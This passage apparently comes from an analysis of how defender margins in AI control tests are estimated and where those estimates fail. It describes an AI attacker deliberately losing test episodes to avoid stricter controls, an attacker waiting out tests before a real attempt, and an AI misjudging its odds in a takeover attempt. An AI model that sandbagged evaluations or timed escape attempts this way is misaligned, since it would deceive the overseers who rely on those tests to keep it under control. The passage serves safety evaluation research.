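The estimate assumes that the attacker tried its best. Suppose an attacker could win 30% of episodes but deliberately loses 99 out of every 100 that it could have won. It would win about 3 in 1,000, the same record as before, although the defender's true lead is only about 147 points. More episodes would narrow the interval around 0.3% without revealing the problem. An AI might lose deliberately to avoid stricter controls. Testers can look for signs of this in the logs, or train the attacker to win and see whether its win rate jumps, but neither check can prove that the attacker tried its best.

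An attacker might also have reasons to hold back in a test that don't apply in a real attack, or the reverse. Being caught in a test usually has no consequences for the attacker. A real attacker that expects to be shut down after a failure may wait, as the paperclip-making AI does, so it could make far fewer attempts than in the test but win a larger share of them.

The estimate also assumes that the test resembles the real target. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the equivalent premise in their work the transport assumption. It can be hard even to tell what stopped the attacker. In *ACEA* (2026), an arena in which language models attack and defend a target model, a deliberately minimal defence recorded a perfect defence rate over 30 rounds without blocking anything, because the target model refused all 30 attacks by itself. A second run with a different target gave the same result.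 A large margin calculated from those rounds would vanish if the same defence had to protect a more compliant target.

Rodriguez's summary makes a related point about nuclear war, that nobody can rehearse a first strike or malware campaign against the actual target. Like the tester, an AI attacker that has practised only on copies doesn't know its true win probability. If it needs near-certainty before acting, this uncertainty may deter it. But it may also misjudge its chances, act too early and do great damage in the attempt. The margin required for lasting control doesn't account for that damage.
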